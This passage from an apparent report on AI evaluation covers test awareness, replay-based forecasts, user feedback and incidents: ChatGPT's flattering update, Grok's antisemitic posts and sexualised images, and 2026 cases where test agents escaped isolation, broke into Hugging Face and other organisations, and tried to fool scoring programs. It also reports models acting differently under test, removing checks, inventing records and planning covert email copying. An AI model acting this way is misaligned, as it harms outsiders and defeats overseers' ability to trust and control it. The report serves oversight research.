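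This experiment is better evidence than a correlation, because Hsu and Arnesen changed what the model believed and saw its behaviour change. However, they tested only six models, all from one company, and matched test cases with real ones only approximately. Research on other models supports the same conclusion. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different beliefs about a test affect behaviour differently, and that testers should report how common each belief is rather than a single overall figure. In one *SayDo* episode, the model suspected that refusing was the correct response, but decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

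It is unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, and other work in which this had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were only weakly correlated, so a single score is a poor measure of how aware a model is.

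Testers cannot apply a fixed correction for a model recognising that it is being tested, because the size and even the direction of the effect depend on what the model thinks the testers want. After testing GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in tests the model recognised "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, as the news site Transformer reported. Even when such tests find no misbehaviour at all, testers cannot use the rule of three to put an upper limit on how often the model will misbehave in use.

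Developers can respond by measuring how a model's behaviour differs between tests and use. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track this difference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, compares how often its model mentions a test in safety tests and in real use, much as Williams and colleagues did. The rates were similar except in tests with jailbreaks. In those, the model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which is perhaps what it should do. However, a model that recognises tests without mentioning them would pass this check.

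Models may also become better at recognising replayed conversations. OpenAI says that each generation of its models is better at noticing inconsistencies, and that a model can recognise even a replay if the simulated tools return implausible results. The earlier replies may be another clue, because in a forecast the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote them. UK AISI, the British institute that tested Astra, inserted text that contradicted a model's preferences into its side of a conversation. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, and it never reported inserted text when there was none. The comparison that produced the figures of 5.38% and 5.12% would not have revealed this weakness, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that it had begun itself.

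### Who seems to be asking

A model may treat testers differently from the public because it recognises who they are, even if it doesn't suspect a test. The average effects that Transluce reported in August 2026 were small, but the effects vary widely between individuals. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, describes these differences in detail.

Researchers gave Claude models the same tasks as if from 280 different users. A quarter were well-known people in AI, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary members of the public. The model learned who the user was from an email address and a short note, as it might in normal use of Claude Code. It had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade another answer, and respond to possibly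 harmful requests.

When the user was one of the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it said it would. It also marked answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. These shifts are tiny, but when the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to do so when the user was the linguist Emily Bender. Neither had done anything to cause this, and Zhong and colleagues think it is an accident of training. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with an ordinary user.

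The models' reasoning rarely showed why their behaviour had shifted. In the main experiment, less than 1% of responses mentioned who the user was. Some older models had mentioned it often, but the newest GPT and Claude models almost never did, even when their behaviour shifted.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that tests with invented names and companies may miss behaviour that depends on real ones. They mostly measured models' answers to fixed questions rather than their actions in important work, and saw nothing clearly harmful. Outright refusals changed little. A safety researcher who tries a model under her own name is not a typical user, but these findings give no reason to discard existing tests.

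Deployment Simulation avoids part of this problem because its questions come from the public. However, OpenAI removes names and other identifying details before replaying a conversation. This protects users' privacy, but it also removes the information a model would need to treat one person differently from another. If a future model deceived only certain people, a replay of anonymous conversations would probably miss the deception.

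### A test made by users

On the evidence so far, the most predictive test is to replay earlier users' conversations with the new model. Testing and production are therefore partly one process. Conversations with GPT-5.2 become the test for GPT-5.4, and conversations with GPT-5.4 then show how good that test was and become the next one. A firm would have worse tests if it refused to learn from users, but if it relied only on them, it would discover failures after release that a replay could have shown earlier.

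This makes a product's first release the hardest to test, since there is nothing to replay, but a small staged release can supply the material. At 40 million health questions a day, one day's release to 1% of users would yield 400,000 questions, more than the 300,000 that the rule of three requires for a rate of 1 in 100,000. The developer could then test a corrected version on those questions before anyone else received it.

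It also gives the developer an advantage over anyone who wants to check its work, because the conversations are private. Even METR's evaluators inside Anthropic may not see customers' data. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations.

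Williams and colleagues had the models answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Forecasts based on these answers were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

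An auditor could therefore use public conversations as a rough check on a developer's claims. If the developer claimed a rate of 1 per 100,000 and the estimate from WildChat was 20 per 100,000, she would have good reason to ask questions, but she could not tell whether the true rate was 1 or 2. WildChat may also be less useful for checking other companies' models, since all its conversations were with OpenAI's. A newer public collection would help, particularly one that included agents at work.

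Agents are the hardest systems to replay. A chatbot's reply depends only on the conversation, but an agent's next step depends on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original run. Letting an untested model act on real files and services could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original record, a copy of the files from that day, examples of past results and read-only access to network services. They then asked a third model to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% once the simulator had all these aids, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

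They did this with about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in the simulation, it misbehaved about as often as it had the first time. This shows that the simulation was a good imitation, but repeating old tasks is a weaker test than predicting how a new model will behave. They also used the simulation to forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour, but did not report whether the forecast was accurate.

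### New uses and rare catastrophes

Replaying old questions can reveal new failures, as it would have with calculator hacking, but it can't show how a model will handle questions that nobody has asked yet. People use a more capable model for new things, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about a sudden jump in what models can do. The OpenAI model that worked for very long periods and evaded its restrictions marked such a jump, since no earlier conversation contained a task of that kind. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, made the same objection to sampling real use when he told Krywko that it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

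A replay also stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues found no clear benefit from simulating more replies, but a model can change what its users write next. Someone who gets constant agreement, as users did from the overly flattering update of 2025, may make claims they would never have made to the older model, and the old conversations don't include those claims.

The study also left out business customers, programs that use the models directly, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A person planning a crime has more reason than most to be in one of these groups, so the forecasts for criminal requests may be less accurate for dangerous users than for careless ones.

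The same model grades the replies in the simulation and in production. If this grader misses a well-hidden lie in the simulation, it will miss the same kind of lie in production, and the forecast will match the outcome although both figures are too low. To detect dishonesty, the grader relies on the tested model's written reasoning to show what that model intended. As such reasoning becomes harder to monitor, which has already happened with Astra, accurate forecasts will be weaker evidence that the tested model is behaving well.

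OpenAI says that the method cannot measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disaster occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has a 9.5% chance of including it, the same poor odds as before. Replaying millions more would improve the odds. But even a precise rate is of limited use for the worst failures, because a single copied recipe for a pathogen may be too many. A developer needs to know whether the model can produce such a recipe at all, which red teaming and tests of dangerous abilities are better suited to investigate.

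OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the company's simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a great deal of computing power search for ways to make a model misbehave. According to Infobae, these audits have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them, and invented records without telling the user. The audits do not measure how often users will encounter such behaviour, because the auditing agents seek out the situations that provoke it.

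## Which failures users find, and which they miss

Chatbot users come across failures that no tester was looking for, but they report only some of them. The most cited example is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Users exposed this fault, which their own approval had helped cause.

### The flattering update, day by day

OpenAI had a warning a month earlier, in March 2025, when Altman and other company leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company was then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and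 child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress, so it did not see how common such conversations were.

Engineers made many candidates for the next version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and ran an A/B test on the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of a candidate that staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said this team opened an internal chat channel to discuss HH's *sycophancy*, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. OpenAI says that some testers disliked the model's tone, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Either way, the company trusted the A/B test and launched HH.

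- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the release, and it finished on Friday. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".
- By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
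- On Monday 28 April it began the rollback, which took about a day.

Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

OpenAI suspects that the flattery came from how it trained the update. In reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each reply, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, and a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited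 flattery.

The public exposed within days the sycophancy that OpenAI's fixed tests had missed, and supporters of learning from users can cite this. A fixed test could also have caught it. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI was still developing its own.

Users in the A/B test liked the model but the public objected to it, probably in part because the test collected private reactions to private conversations, whereas the complaints spread in public. People enjoy praise for their own business plans and may even think they deserve it, but they can easily see that it is absurd to praise a stranger's plan for a soggy cereal cafe.

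OpenAI withdrew the blatantly flattering version within days after users complained, but the rollback left a milder one in use. This was GG, a version from late March, which Altman had implied was too flattering when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. A less flattering default model came only in August, with GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. We cannot tell from these cases how many of the people would have become ill anyway.

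### Two failures of Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Late on 7 July, another update restored some discarded instructions. Grok began to praise Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the chatbot 16 hours after the update.

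xAI's engineers then experimented with the instructions to find out which ones were responsible. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that they blamed three passages, one of which told Grok to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". Grok had apparently followed this by matching the tone of extremist posts. Musk gave a different explanation. According to Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours on the instructions, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. Both may be right, since an instruction to match the tone of a conversation does most damage in a model that is ready to imitate anything.

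Users deserve some of the credit for the quick correction. *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that xAI thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify problems.

The second failure lasted much longer. According to a report on Newswav, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter photographs of real people. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

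Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the 4.4 million images and checked a selection by hand. They estimate conservatively that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, used a broader definition and estimated just over three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

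Outsiders noticed almost at once that Grok was generating sexualised images of women and minors. Indicator reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, was already seeing about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. On 5 January, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) presented an analysis of 20,000 images and 50,000 requests. Women who found altered pictures of themselves demanded that X delete them. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

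X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) notes that non-paying users could still use the feature to digitally undress someone. About a week later, X said it would stop everyone from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Users could still make sexual images in private on Grok's separate app and website.

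| | ChatGPT's flattery | Grok's antisemitic posts | Grok's sexualised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Some testers before launch, then users | Users of X and xAI's staff | Women in the images, researchers and governments |
| Known scale | 500 million weekly users of ChatGPT | No count from xAI | At least 1.8 million images in nine days |
| First correction | After about 3 days | After 16 hours | After about 10 days |
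| What remained | An earlier version that also flattered users | The model that Musk blamed | Private use in the app and on the website |

xAI took longest over the images, though they were as public as the antisemitic posts. The people asking for them were getting what they wanted, and the harm fell on others. Traffic was also at a record, so a company that judged the feature by usage would have thought it a success. Learning from users corrects a fault quickly only if the people who complain can make the developer act.

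### What users notice and want to report

Users report a failure only if they notice it and want someone to fix it. They tend to report output that is odd, offensive or broken. A public chatbot that ran in 2022 asked people why they had given a thumbs-down, and *nonsensical* and *off topic* accounted for about 86% of the answers, according to the figures in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023).

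Users may not complain about most failures. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Williams and colleagues also used. AI models tagged each message for signs such as frustration or an ignored correction, and Claude Opus 4.6 used the tags to classify 63% of the conversations as failures. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those failures. Another 12% were visible, and the rest were mixed.

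These percentages are rough. Two AI models agreed on 94% of the judgements about failure when both worked from the same tags, but on only 86% when they read the conversations themselves. In most of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never responded to the AI's answer. When Potts and Sudhof left these conversations out, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. They also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But the original users never saw the new answers, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have complained.

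The study is more useful for the kinds of failure it describes. In the most common kind, the user abruptly leaves. In another, the system answers a slightly different question and neither it nor the user mentions the difference. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where a crash shows the user that something is wrong.

Errors that people cannot check give no such signal. Potts and Sudhof call a wrong answer a *confidence trap* when the system gives it with complete assurance and the user accepts it. The man who replaced his table salt with bromide saw no reason to complain, because he thought the advice was good.

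Users may not complain about flattery because they enjoy it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel with the AI, flattering answers left people less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

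Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for replies that could give people false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. The most common kind of severe case, which could distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, the worrying ones received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

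The ratings also depended on whether people realised something had gone wrong. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations more favourably than average. Those who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values gave much lower ratings, and many had expressed regret. Someone who sends an ex-partner a message Claude wrote, and then thinks "it wasn't me", knows there is something to complain about, while someone Claude has convinced of a conspiracy may be grateful. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and each rating covers a whole conversation, not the particular reply that pleased or harmed someone.

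Some harm builds up too slowly for any one reply to seem wrong. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this does not prove that ChatGPT harmed the heaviest users. If it did, they would have had trouble reporting it, because a thumbs-down applies to one answer and the harm would have built up over many.

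Users are also poorly placed to report harm to third parties, who may never have used the system. The women in Grok's pictures could object because Grok posted the pictures publicly. Someone whose photograph a stranger alters in the private app may never find out.

Users who deliberately misuse an AI system are very unlikely to report it. A fraudster, for example, has no reason to complain that a chatbot wrote him a convincing letter. According to TechSpot (2026), a spokesperson for X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". The threat of punishment may deter some people, but someone other than the user has to detect the misuse before anyone can be punished.

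### How a report reaches the developer, and where it gets lost

Few users report bad answers, even when they only have to click a thumbs-down button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. In nine weeks and about 36,000 turns of conversation, they rated some 200 answers, or 0.6%. An automated analysis classified about 7% of their messages as expressing displeasure with the previous answer. Even if every rating had been a complaint about one of those answers, the ratings would have covered fewer than one in ten. The main obstacle was that the developers, though professionals using their employer's own tool, did not want to interrupt their work. Members of the public may behave differently.

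A thumbs-down is somewhat more reliable than a thumbs-up. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a report on a chatbot that learned from the public, independent raters agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. Developers can't tell from either rating what was wrong. *Feedback by Design* (2026) tested an interface that helps people put their objections into words. People who used it gave more feedback and related it more closely to their goals, but it took more effort, and they still struggled to express themselves clearly.

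People also tend to comment on their own tasks. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, of whom 94 said they were motivated to give feedback about their particular use and 32 mentioned social or ethical concerns. A company that relies on ratings will therefore hear more about answers that failed the user than about answers that harmed someone else.

Researchers and security specialists need a way to report problems in more detail than a click allows. Many software companies run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. These work well for faults that engineers can reproduce and repair, such as one that lets a user read another customer's data. They work less well for a model that sometimes flatters people, because no single line of code causes the flattery and engineers may not be able to reproduce it. When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023,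 it excluded most problems with what its models wrote. Anthropic later offered to pay for universal jailbreaks, which are easier to demonstrate.

Even experienced researchers may not know where to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (2026) points out that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. The same flaw can affect many companies' systems, but a report to one developer does little to speed up reports to others. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' chatbots may have to report it to each company separately.

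*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies. Researchers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules, which would make flaws easier to report, reproduce and rank by urgency. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who look for them in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, so the person with the universal jailbreak could reach all five companies with one report.

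The legal promise matters because a company can otherwise obstruct the people best able to find its failures. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says X blocked his organisation's research into nonconsensual sexual images on the platform. The shared infrastructure would need careful rules, because circulating a jailbreak before anyone has fixed it gives more people a chance to misuse it. The proposal would mostly help outsiders who already know they have found a flaw, and would do little for the man with bromide poisoning, who did not know there was anything to report.

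Incident databases collect cases after harm has occurred. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies heavily on press coverage, so a case usually has to interest a journalist to be included. Such a database can show that similar failures have happened at several companies, but not how common they are. A developer may also need the original conversation to find the cause of a failure.

A report can also reach the right people but change too little. The March 2025 emails went to the head of OpenAI, who passed them on, but the company released a more flattering model the following month.

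Automated analysis of conversations avoids many of these obstacles because users don't have to complain. Nam and colleagues' method found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the ratings did. Two people checked a sample of its labels and found 75% of them correct. But the method measures whether users are pleased, so it cannot detect a wrong answer that satisfies them.

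A developer can also search for signs of harm directly. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. Journalists had found only 50 or so crises, although the two figures measure different things. Many of the 560,000 may also have been ill before they used ChatGPT. The search for fraud and foreign influence would not have revealed these signs, but OpenAI could have looked for them earlier.

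Developers can also find failures by using their own products. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system whose 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of a series of failures. Having a person look at the product as a user would found more of these failures than any other method. The team set aside half an hour a week for this, during which nobody was allowed to write code. The series consists of failures that the tests had missed, so it cannot show that people generally find more faults than tests do. The team also had a language model criticise the previous day's output. It found real faults, including an invented claim and two bugs in itself, but one of its own errors made it wrongly report that a text had been cut short.

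## What each method costs when a failure cannot be undone

If users have to discover a fault, it will harm some of them before the developer can remove it. The number of users harmed depends on how readily people report the fault and how quickly the developer reacts.

Suppose that each failure harms one person, that users report a share *q* of failures, and that the developer needs *k* reports to recognise that something is wrong. On average, *k*/*q* failures will have occurred by then. The system goes on failing until the rollback. If it gives *v* responses a day, a share λ of them fail, and the rollback comes *d* days after recognition, this adds λ*vd* failures. In total,

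people harmed = *k*/*q* + λ*vd*.

Suppose a developer needs 20 user reports before it starts a rollback, and users report 5% of failures. The system gives 10 million responses a day and fails once in 100,000, so it harms 100 people a day. The developer gets its 20th report after four days, when the fault has harmed 400 people. The rollback takes two more days, about as long as OpenAI needed for its flattering update, and the fault harms another 200 people in that time, for a total of 600.

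If the developer releases the system to only 1% of users, the fault harms one person a day. It still takes 400 failures to produce twenty reports, which now takes 400 days. The fault harms only two more people during the rollback period, for a total of 402.

The developer could also search conversations automatically for signs of failure. If this lets it learn of half the failures instead of 5%, it can recognise the fault after only 40 failures.

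| | Developer learns of 5% of failures | Developer learns of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Released to everyone | 400 + 200 = 600 people; recognition takes 4 days | 40 + 200 = 240 people; 10 hours |
| Released to 1% of users | 400 + 2 = 402 people; 400 days | 40 + 2 = 42 people; 40 days |

As in the earlier example of health questions, staging limits only the harm after discovery. Better detection reduces the harm before it.

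No company would keep a release at 1% for 400 days. If this developer opened it to everyone after a month, the fault would harm 30 people in that month, another 370 over the next four days, and 200 more before the rollback, for a total of 600 again. If monitoring found half the failures, a release to 6% of users would reveal the fault in about a week and harm 52 people.

When people enjoy a kind of failure or never notice it, many more failures occur before the problem is recognized. If users report only one in 1,000, recognition takes 20,000 failures, no matter how few people have access.

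The other methods change different parts of this calculation. For example, by the rule of three, a test with 300,000 responses has a 95% chance of revealing this fault before release, which cuts the expected number of people harmed from 600 to 30. But if there is a 50% chance that the testers never thought of the kind of question that triggers the fault, the expected number is 315.

A supervisor who stops failures before they take effect reduces both terms, provided she reports what she stops. If she catches half of the failures and nobody else reports any, she will have sent 20 reports after 40 failures. The 20 she missed will have harmed someone. Half of the next 200 also do harm, which brings the total to 120 harmful failures.

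An annual audit is too slow to be the main way of finding such a fault. A fault that began six months before the audit would harm more than 18,000 people if nobody else noticed it. An auditor can do more good by checking whether the developer learns of half its failures and can roll back in two days.

The model assumes that all failures are equally harmful and equally easy to notice, and that the first 1% of users behave like everyone else. It leaves out false reports, which in practice take up the time of the people looking for real ones. The 400 failures are an average, and chance could easily make the number 300 or 500. The model also assumes that the developer acts as soon as it has enough reports, which xAI did not do with Grok's images, and that the rollback ends the harm.

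### Harm that remains after a rollback

Rolling back a chatbot cannot bring back someone who died after following its advice. If an agent leaks a password, the account holder can change it, but nobody can make a stranger forget a leaked medical record. A developer also cannot recall published model weights, such as GPT-2's.

Counting people is a poor guide to these harms because it treats 600 spoiled dinners as 600 times as bad as one death. Even if the developer recognised every fault from its first failure and rolled back instantly, the formula would still give one person harmed. A single death may be unacceptable, and one person who receives a recipe for a pathogen may harm thousands of others.

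Some harm is irreversible only because of how people set up the system. An email program that holds each message for ten minutes gives the user time to cancel it. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports OpenAI's disclosure on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, so there was nothing to undo. A check between writing a script and running it can be more useful than a very fast response afterwards.

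Developers test before release partly to prevent irreversible harm, but in 2026 several tests harmed people who were not users at all.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

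According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking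 for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack:

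- In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but advised that it need not stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. It repaired the service and resumed testing two days later.

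The managers who led the response in July did not realise that the agents were cooperating, although other staff had seen signs of it. In the model's terms, OpenAI had at least three reports but did not recognise what they meant. A better monitor would have helped little unless someone had combined its alerts with what colleagues already knew.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It informed law enforcement and published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July and concerned a different intrusion, in which agents had by then gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The next day OpenAI connected its agents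 with the attack on Hugging Face, told the company and began disabling the test. It stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, two weeks after the attack began.

The evidence for the number of agents and their apparent motives is the independent team's reading of messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' work. The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself, because METR's investigation did not cover the company's detection and response. OpenAI has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on, but it may have missed others.

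OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free in this investigation. It also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

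### Breaches that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

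Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and notified the organisations four days later. The earliest breach dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had waited for complaints, it might never have learned of the breaches. Spot checks would probably have missed them too. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a breach, so someone who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one.

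The search missed a set of records. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth breach, from January. It then scanned 481 million records of tests and training, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic's alignment assessment reports no further cases as serious as these four.

In one breach, Claude downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. In another, it uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. The library's security systems removed the program after about an hour. By then, 15 real computers had run it, and Claude had obtained a security company's credentials and used them to go further into the company's systems. Removing the program prevented more infections but did not undo that intrusion.

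Anthropic first blamed the configuration error and suggested that the models had believed, arguably with good reason, that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of this explanation. When researchers replayed parts of the software-library case and made it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not predicted misbehaviour this severe.

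Anthropic has since built tests based on the failures. In a simulated version of the software-library case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the results may not show what they would do on the real internet. METR has agreed to investigate all four breaches over an initial eight weeks.

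These tests were in one respect more dangerous than a public release, because the models ran without the filters Anthropic applies to the versions its customers use. Anthropic says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three breaches it studied in depth. But a developer has to measure what a model can do without filters before it can decide how strong they need to be, so the sensible response is to contain the tests better. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four breaches. However, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment it had designed to isolate them.

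Isolation also makes a test less realistic, which matters if models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Jungco (2026), in *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests*, counts 19 such actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, including deception and attempts to plant malicious code. Independent testers can therefore put outsiders at risk just as developers can. When a test involves attacking computers, it is usually better to accept a less realistic result than to endanger people who never agreed to take part.

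Nobody knows how many others have been affected by tests. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may turn out to be harmless. California alleges at least 80 cyber incidents in its lawsuit against OpenAI. According to a Russian-language report by Inc. Russia, California says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations, that some cases involved employees' personal data, and that most cases had never become public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety. Even if proven, 80 incidents would be few compared with the 600 people in the example, but a break-in at a company can affect everyone whose data it holds.

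### Which method suits which failure

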